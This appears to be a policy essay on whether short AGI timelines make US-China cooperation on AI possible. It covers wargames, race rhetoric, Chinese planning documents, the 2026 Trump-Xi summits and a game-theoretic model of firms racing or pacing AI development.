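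Players in Two Moonshots often wanted more investment, looser energy regulations, and access for AI companies to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's normal procedures.

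The players all faced the same 12-month Chinese target, so the date cannot explain why they disagreed, but their views on danger and first-mover advantage can, much as the earlier models predict. Players also argued about whether the technical claims behind the date were true, and how much time they thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI.

The exercise is weaker evidence about whether a short timeline makes officials more or less willing to hold back, because no group played with AGI ten years away. RAND could test this by giving half the groups a 12-month target and the other half a ten-year one, and changing nothing else. The evidence is also limited because Predd and colleagues report tendencies instead of votes, and because people make decisions more freely for a pretend country than for a real one.

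TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a separate wargame in Paris, in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. CNAS recommends that the US government run its own exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

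### Who gains from the race story

Some critics think American companies persuaded Washington that it was in a race with China. The most detailed version of this charge is a Transformer article based on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, telling the president that America must win the AI war. Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One of the officials later decided it was a sales pitch.

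The companies also use China to argue for things that have little to do with it. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded the think tanks whose staff and research helped shape Biden's chip policy. The article acknowledges that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns. Buchanan appears to be one. He now advises Anthropic, but he was arguing for the importance of computing power before Anthropic existed.

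Belief and commercial interest are hard to separate here because they often favor the same policy. Anthropic warns that China must not build powerful AI first, and it also competes with Chinese developers who need chips. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that export controls implicitly subsidize American AI companies by holding back their strongest competitors. Nvidia, whose interests run against the controls, calls them misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

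Companies cite the same race to argue for and against selling chips, so belief in the race can't by itself explain which policy the government picks. Lobbying can explain some of it. Buchanan recalls that Nvidia was unhappy about the 2022 controls but that they survived, which he says is because the facts mattered more than the pressure. Nvidia's position fared much better under Trump, at least until the scandal.

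The argument that the United States must not fall behind China in AI is also older than short AGI timelines. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Few people in Washington expected AGI then, and a company with something to gain could make the same argument even if every forecast put AGI as late as 2050.

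## What Beijing believes, and the 2026 talks between Trump and Xi

American officials and companies can talk of a race with China regardless of when they expect AGI, but a deal between the two countries also depends on when Beijing expects it. "Beijing" includes at least three groups that may disagree: the planners who write national strategy, the companies that build the models, and the leaders who would sign a deal.

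### What the planners wrote

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, much as the Internet+ initiative of 2015 did with the internet, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, goes slightly further and says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The plan runs to 2030, so on a short timeline AGI would arrive before it ends. Planners who expected that would probably have asked for more than exploration.

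The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it could mean a system that equals people at most mental work, or just one that is useful in many industries. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which fits the second meaning better.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Five years is not a long horizon, but planners who ask that question are treating AI as a tool for running the country and expect to keep governing after those five years.

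### What the companies want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. They have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is rough and leaves out Alibaba, which can pay for AI research from its other businesses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees the same contrast across the industry, with American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

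But low spending is only weak evidence that a lab doesn't expect AGI soon. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to put everything into scale. A lab that expected AGI in 2028 but couldn't get the chips might spend as little as one that expected it in 2045.

Chinese researchers also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with each other, about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that a true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If they are right, putting AI into robots and factories is partly AGI research, and a cap on large training runs might barely slow that research. Americans who take China's industrial focus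 as proof that it isn't racing may then be counting some AGI research as mere adoption.

### Could the silence be misleading?

A government racing towards a decisive weapon would not announce it in a five-year plan. Official documents also take a long time to write, and the AI+ Initiative came out before most of the progress that changed American forecasts in 2026. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would eventually take AGI seriously, and its silence in 2025 doesn't prove him wrong.

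How Beijing allocates computing power is better evidence of what it believes than its documents are. China has so few advanced chips that a serious state project would probably have to pool them, and Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to do so. This is good evidence against a large open programme but weaker evidence against a hidden one, since outsiders can't reliably see what a data centre is computing, and Transformer was arguing that Americans have overstated the race.

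The evidence since then is mixed. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). This is consistent with competing for markets. In September, however, Xi Jinping said in Washington that both countries must ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and he repeated the point in November. Xi is now concerned enough about losing control of AI to raise it with an American president, but he has not said when he expects AGI.

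Beijing refused the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, but refusing would make sense whether it expected AGI soon or much later. Beijing seems to take powerful AI more seriously than it did in 2025, but nothing public suggests that the Chinese state has organised itself around AGI arriving early.

### When only one side is patient

Suppose Washington expects AGI in three years and Beijing expects it in twenty. With the earlier payoffs and a strong temptation to cheat (*T* = 20), Washington would keep a deal only if Beijing could respond to a breach within about four months. Beijing would keep the same deal even if Washington took up to 2.2 years to respond. If responding actually takes a year, only Beijing would keep the deal. Chinese analysts can work this out because Americans publish their forecasts.

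The less patient country therefore determines how good the inspections have to be. That country also needs closer monitoring, so a deal based on these numbers would inspect American data centres more often than Chinese ones, which the Senate would be very unlikely to accept.

Patience does have one advantage, which is that being cheated does less harm to a patient country. If Beijing expects AGI in twenty years, it may lose little from a year of holding back alone compared with what it would gain from two decades of mutual restraint. This table shows the highest probability of American cheating at which Beijing should still try the deal. It assumes a one-year lag, a payoff of 3 a year for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, and that the United States either cheats from the first day or never does.

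| Beijing's yearly payoff while it holds back alone | Highest chance of American cheating that Beijing can accept |
|---|---|
| **0** | 96% |
| **−10** | 67% |
| **−100** | 18% |

In the top row, Beijing should take the deal even if it is almost sure that Washington will cheat. In the bottom row, being left behind for a year is a disaster, so modest doubt that Washington will comply is enough to keep Beijing out.

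Some Americans want to persuade China that AGI is near so that it will agree to slow down. If Beijing came to share that forecast, it would have more reason to want a deal, provided it also feared losing control of AI. But it would also be much more afraid of a year of American cheating, and more tempted to cheat itself.

Different time horizons usually make trade easier, because a patient party can lend to an impatient one and both gain. If Beijing expects AGI in twenty years and Washington expects it in three, a reward in year ten is worth far more today to Beijing than to Washington. Washington could therefore promise Beijing a generous reward in year ten, in return for Chinese restraint now, and believe it was giving up almost nothing. But Washington would believe this only because it doesn't expect the rivalry to last until the reward is due, which gives Beijing reason to doubt that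 Washington would deliver it.

### AGI talk as a pretext

A Chinese official who expects AGI in twenty years also needs an explanation for Washington's hurry to keep chips from China. The simplest is that Washington wants to hold China back and is using AGI as an excuse.

Chinese commentators have said similar things. When news of planned AI talks came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators wrote that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, Asia Times reports. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and they generally thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Washington did tighten its chip rules in November, three days before the two presidents met.

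Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script. It was easy to dismiss as one because Amodei wanted a slowdown that preserved the American lead and a ban on selling China powerful chips. Later that month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship with the United States includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Wang was talking about the whole relationship, not AI in particular, but his phrase would rule out seeking a decisive strategic advantage.

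Beijing can't tell from American chip controls whether Washington sincerely fears AGI, because a government that only wanted to contain China would also restrict chips. Limits on American labs would be better evidence of that fear, since containing China doesn't require them.

Some Chinese scholars are more hopeful. A Fudan University centre wrote after the May summit that the prospects for cooperation on AI remain promising "over the long term" (Fudan University (2026)). That is encouraging for a country willing to wait, but an American who expects AGI in 2029 may consider it irrelevant because cooperation could come too late.

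### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits, described the nuclear agreement that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. That gave Beijing a reason unrelated to AGI to discount American promises, because they can expire at the next election.

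Anthropic's Mythos model did more than any forecast to restart the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the model's debut alarmed both governments shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and that officials then began to explore an emergency channel for AI. The Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject until a few weeks earlier. This is some evidence against the claim that more powerful AI only makes rivals more determined to race. However, officials were reacting to a system that already existed, and they can take such a system seriously without believing any forecast for 2029.

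China announced a new AI dialogue after the May visit. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. Transformer reported that Bessent had written earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

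Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed on, which are similar but not identical. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

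| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Communication channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the new term does not appear in Xinhua's list. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so the name of the dialogue is not evidence of when his administration expects AI to surpass people. The term could still cause trouble if the two governments ever agreed to limit "superintelligence", because one might take that to mean all AI and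 the other only AI far beyond human ability.

Neither text limits AI development. Xinhua lists the AI dialogue seventh of eight outcomes.

The channel was still vague. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

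Analysts still saw some value in the summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but says the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Xinhua's list also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if a failed training run looked like sabotage.

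### Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue, after the next summit, to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

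Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but not one for AI. Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

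Bessent described the best-known result of the meeting to CNBC the next day, once he was back in the United States. He said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, including his statement that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

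Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. It is compatible with Bessent's account, because a rule that AI must always stay under human control would cover weapons too. But Xi stated a general principle, while Bessent describes a specific commitment. The United States would have a poor basis for accusing China of breaking a commitment that only the American side has described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the commitment would work.

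If both governments stand by it, the commitment goes well beyond Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. The promise is fairly easy to make in peacetime, since neither country's generals want their own AI to start a war. It would be harder to keep during a war, when waiting for human approval might make one side slower than the other. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check that the other is complying. The commitment also limits only what armed forces may do with AI, leaving both countries free to build AI as powerful as they like.

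It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen, and the two presidents did discuss AI there, so both governments could say they held the exchange as promised. But Xinhua's account mentions no session of the dialogue, and a few sentences between presidents are not the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had described.

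### What kind of test this was

The United States and China talked about AI at three summits in 2026 and agreed on something each time, even though forecasters shortened their AGI timelines and Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. This is evidence that short timelines don't make all cooperation on AI futile. The two governments can evidently compete and talk at once, although CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip restrictions to strain the détente.

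Aschenbrenner's claim survives this fairly well, because it concerns limits on development. The measures the two governments agreed on don't depend on either side expecting years of further cooperation. A warning that an AI system has escaped helps the country that receives it straight away, and the country that sends it avoids having an accident mistaken for an attack. A cap on training is different, and nothing the two governments published in September proposed one, or proposed counting chips or letting in inspectors. The talks therefore didn't show that such a deal is impossible, because nobody tried to make one.

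Fearon expects governments that doubt they could enforce a deal to discuss procedures and sign vague statements. The talks fit that description, since they concern an undefined technology and include a channel for undefined incidents. But a serious negotiation might look much the same in its first six months, especially when the tools to verify a stricter deal don't exist yet. Sarah Kreps told ABC News after the September summit that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

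The next few months should help distinguish between these explanations. Governments that were talking only for show would have little reason to agree on what counts as an incident, name the officials who answer the channel, or show each other how they test their models. Each government could take these steps without trusting the other's forecast of AGI, and doing so would leave both better prepared if they later wanted limits. Xi has said he intends to attend the G20 summit in the United States, but the summit may not be the place to take these steps. According to Stan, Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

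## Whether the belief could make itself true

Beijing has not organised itself around AGI arriving early, but it might if it became convinced that Washington had. People who call short timelines a self-fulfilling prophecy sometimes mean this, though the phrase covers three claims. One is that expecting AGI soon attracts money and talent, which bring it sooner. Another is that each country races because it expects the other to. The third is that people who expect every agreement to fail don't build the tools an agreement would need.

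Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if AGI is twenty years away, it might be impossible to bring it into this decade with any plausible amount of money, but the two countries could still start a race because each thought the other had already started.

### Buying an earlier date

A forecast of AGI can persuade investors to pay for chips, data centres and researchers. Developers then train larger models and run more experiments. Their progress makes the forecast look more credible, which attracts more money.

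Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is a clear example of investment based on an AGI forecast. He started it shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and by the spring of 2026 it managed over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer. That is very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres. And when a fund buys a company's shares from another investor, the company gets no new money, although a higher share price can help it raise some. The AI companies' own spending matters more, but they might not spend much less if they expected AGI later, because they also have ordinary commercial reasons to spend.

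The size of the effect depends on whether belief raises spending once or raises its growth rate. Suppose AGI needs training runs 64 times as large as today's, and the largest runs grow fourfold each year, so AGI arrives in three years. If optimism doubled the size of every run from now on, AGI would arrive only six months earlier. But if runs grow fourfold only because of optimism and would otherwise double each year, AGI would take six years without it, and a three-year forecast would be true only because people believed it.

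Extra funding also buys less research when something else is scarce. If there are few good researchers, for example, some of the money just goes into higher salaries.

### Racing because the other side might

The worry that talk of an AI race could cause one predates most short AGI timelines. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. These risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since companies were already competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. But they wanted people to describe AI in ways that would encourage collaboration.

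Ó hÉigeartaigh's talk slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add timelines to the argument. According to one slide, which includes the point "Beliefs matter", AGI was still speculative but might at some point seem imminent. The race might then change because people would see no room for many winners.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is blunter in his later essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to Transformer, he considers this fiction dangerous partly because it could make itself true.

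The essay therefore makes one claim about what China is doing now and another about how China would react to an American race. China's national plans barely mention AGI, which is decent evidence for the first claim, but the plans can't show how Beijing would react.

The belief would have to make itself true in several steps. American officials fear that China will get to AGI first. They respond by helping American companies pursue AGI and by slowing China down, the combination of offence and defence that The Cairo Review describes. The fear also weakens the case for regulating American companies, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms race framing has already had this effect on domestic policy. Chinese officials then see the United States speeding up, dropping safeguards and cutting off China's chips. They conclude that the Americans are racing for a decisive advantage,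 and start a crash programme of their own. The original fear looks justified once American intelligence discovers that programme.

Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either. A Chinese official watching American policy closely would have seen mixed signals, which may be one reason the later steps have not obviously happened.

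### When expectations decide the outcome

Racing is not necessarily a side's best reply, even if it expects the other to race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two competing AI firms to work out when it is.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. A disaster can't happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Its hazard rate either stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further above the threshold.

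A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it when waiting benefits the leader. Once the two are level at the safety threshold, both advance only as fast as the threshold does. As before, a pattern is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it.

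The result depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard rate that would give a race starting at the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. Pacing is stable if the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing is stable if it is at most (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
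|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | yes | no |
| **0.5 to 1.0** | yes | yes |
| **Above 1.0** | no | yes |

Below 0.5, a firm that abandons a joint slowdown gains more from growth than it loses from the danger, whatever its rival does. Above 1.0, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The range between 0.5 and 1.0 is the only one in which expectations determine which of the two patterns occurs.

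Fudenberg and Koh's main example has an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Two firms level at the threshold would each get 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing and about 0.34 by racing, so both prefer pacing. But suppose one firm is slightly ahead and slows down until the other catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and gets 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

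If the rival instead slows down once it draws level, waiting is worth 0.3699 to the leader. The formulas therefore also show how confident the leader must be that its rival will slow down.

| Effective hazard | Leader races from the start | Leader waits, rival races on | Leader waits, rival then slows down | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 0.3704 | 0.3537 | 0.3699 | waiting never pays |
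| **0.8** | 0.3571 | 0.3464 | 0.3699 | 46% |
| **0.9** | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 | 17% |
| **1.0** | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3699 | 0% |

At 0.7, two evenly matched firms could still pace, but a firm with this small lead does slightly better by keeping it. At 0.9, a leader should wait even if it thinks its rival will probably keep racing. Pessimism about the rival can therefore cause a race that both would rather avoid, but near the upper cutoff the pessimism has to be extreme.

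Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.75, the cutoffs would be 0.25 and 0.5. Only pacing would then be stable with a constant hazard of 0.9.

### Impatience, secrecy and governments

A short timeline can enter the model through the discount rate. If the danger grows as a race goes on, impatient firms give less weight to the later, more dangerous part, which lowers the effective hazard. In the main example, the danger rises steadily with the frontier's distance above the threshold. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 would cut the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.47, and pacing would no longer be stable. A strong enough belief that the future is short can therefore make restraint unstable even between firms that trust each other completely.

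That result holds only if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect which patterns are stable. Someone who expects AGI soon may also think the hazard is higher, which favours pacing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm keeps a new AI inside the firm for a fixed time, the lag, before deploying it and revealing it to its rival. The firm can use the lag to build a lead its rival can't undo. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the upper cutoff, it can work with any lag. In the middle region, provided the hazard itself never reaches the upper cutoff, pacing works only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard and the same values of α, β, *g* and the discount rate, the longest lag at which pacing can work is about seven times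 as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside firms, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, not countries, although they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A government that also cared about its people's lives would find pacing easier to support.

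A rival's progress may also hurt governments more than it hurts firms. The width of the middle region is (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the harm a rival's progress does. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the region would run from 0.1 to 1.0. Expectations could therefore decide the outcome over a much wider range of dangers between two countries that fear each other than between two firms.

### Has China reacted?

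The theory shows that a self-fulfilling race is possible. The evidence that one is under way is thin.

The most direct evidence is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This second-hand remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed, but it does suggest that American rhetoric could weaken the people in Beijing who would be most likely to support a deal.

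Chip controls have had more visible effects. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American measures push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But a country that loses access to foreign chips has good reason to make its own, whatever either government believes about AGI. These effects are therefore evidence that the rivalry reinforces itself, but only weak evidence that beliefs about AGI are the cause.

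The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a better-documented case of a false belief that helped drive a build-up. John F. Kennedy and others warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed. The Soviet Union built up too, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Fear of the gap wasn't the only cause, since the US Air Force wanted missiles regardless and the Cuban crisis gave Moscow its own reasons to build.

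A similar mistake about AI might last longer, because satellites can count launchers but can't show what a model can do. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports a 2018 survey in which each American respondent rated the AI research of either China or the United States. Of those who rated China, 52% called its research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those who rated the United States said the same of American research. GovAI warned that exaggerating China's ability could worsen tensions.

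### What messages do to opinion

In an experiment within the same survey, some Americans read a short news article in which a national security official called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read an article in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, or one that paired a similar warning with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of everyone. A control group read no article. Only the Musk article had much effect, and it reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%.

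This is some evidence that race talk doesn't easily create support for a race. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. If that sentence changed people's minds, the experiment couldn't detect the change.

In a later experiment, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Hearing any of the forecasts raised concern but didn't change which policies people wanted. The nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, or more willing to limit automation or pay for retraining. The experiment was about jobs rather than China, so it can't show whether a near date makes people more afraid of a rival, but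 it gives reason to doubt that a nearer date alone would change what the public demands.

Polls in 2026 found more public support for restraint than talk of an AI race would suggest. In April, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. A June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

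*AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on political messages tested by the polling firm Engagious. Some conservative men in the tests worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They wanted a deal because they expected the worst of China, as a player in a stag hunt might.

All of this concerns the public. Officials may react differently because they hear more about Chinese capabilities and would get the blame if the United States fell behind.

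### Tools that nobody builds

Pessimism about agreements can be self-fulfilling even if no one races harder. If officials think no AI deal could ever be verified, they have little reason to pay for monitoring hardware or train inspectors. A few years later the tools still don't exist, so a new official would be right to conclude that a deal couldn't be verified.

Even people who want AI to slow down have these doubts. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

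*AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that many people can be building AI very fast even if speed isn't each one's best selfish move. People who miss this distinction assume that their rivals are committed to winning, so they give up on coordinating with them. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a series of Cambridge essays similarly warns that the arms race framing could become self-fulfilling by narrowing political choices.

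Proposing cooperation can also be politically damaging. When Bernie Sanders called for more cooperation during a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports.

Short timelines make this kind of pessimism more damaging because there is less time to recover from a late start. By the earlier odds, if officials expect AGI in three years, delaying a three-year verification project by two years lowers the chance that it is ready in time from 37% to 19%. If they expect AGI in twenty years, the same delay lowers it only from 86% to 78%.

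This is probably the easiest of the three prophecies to break, because one side can start alone. A company or nonprofit can develop a monitoring tool without asking Beijing, and some already have. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests another cheap step, a survey of American and Chinese AI experts about the risks and how best to address them. According to the paper, many of the answers would contradict each other, but there would perhaps also be some unexpected agreement.

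The pessimists may be right for other reasons. Even with perfect inspections, two governments could refuse a deal because each hoped to win.

### A race without the belief

Much of the race would probably continue even if Washington stopped worrying about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between US companies. These companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit alone is enough to make firms race, with no government involved.

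If this is right, fear of China matters less as a cause of the race than as an obstacle to stopping it. No American company wants to slow down alone. The US government could solve that problem by slowing them all at once, but fear of China gives officials a reason not to.

Belief in a near AGI can also defeat itself. In 2026 it led AI employees and executives to call for a slower pace. The public is worried too, and 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Roussel and colleagues believed that AI poses risks to humanity. If such fears led to a long slowdown, a forecast of AGI in 2028 would have helped make itself false. So far the effect is tiny, since forecasters expect Anthropic's six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

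People who want restraint therefore take a risk when they warn governments that AGI is close. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Policymakers who dismiss it may underestimate the danger of losing control, but they may also be less likely to start a war to prevent a rival from building it. A successful warning could make them take the danger more seriously and also make them more willing to start such a war. The content of the warning probably matters as much as the predicted date, since talk of dominance encourages racing, while talk of losing control encourages restraint. In GovAI's experiment, the only article that clearly shifted opinion was the Musk article, which was about danger.

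### Telling these explanations apart

If expectations of AGI drive investment, spending should fall when forecasters move their dates later, even if AI companies' revenue holds up. If ordinary business drives it, spending should follow revenue. This is hard to test while timelines are shortening and revenue is growing.

The order of events in China would help show what was driving the rivalry between governments. If Beijing began to pool its computing power after an aggressive American announcement, when no striking new model had recently appeared, that would support the view that American behaviour provoked a race. If it did so after a technical shock like the debut of Mythos, the technology itself would be the likelier cause.

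Researchers could also repeat GovAI's experiment with a control group that reads nothing about an arms race. They could separately vary what participants are told about when AGI is due and whether the rival is racing, to see which changes their choices. GovAI had planned to survey Chinese respondents too, but a study of officials in both countries would be better.

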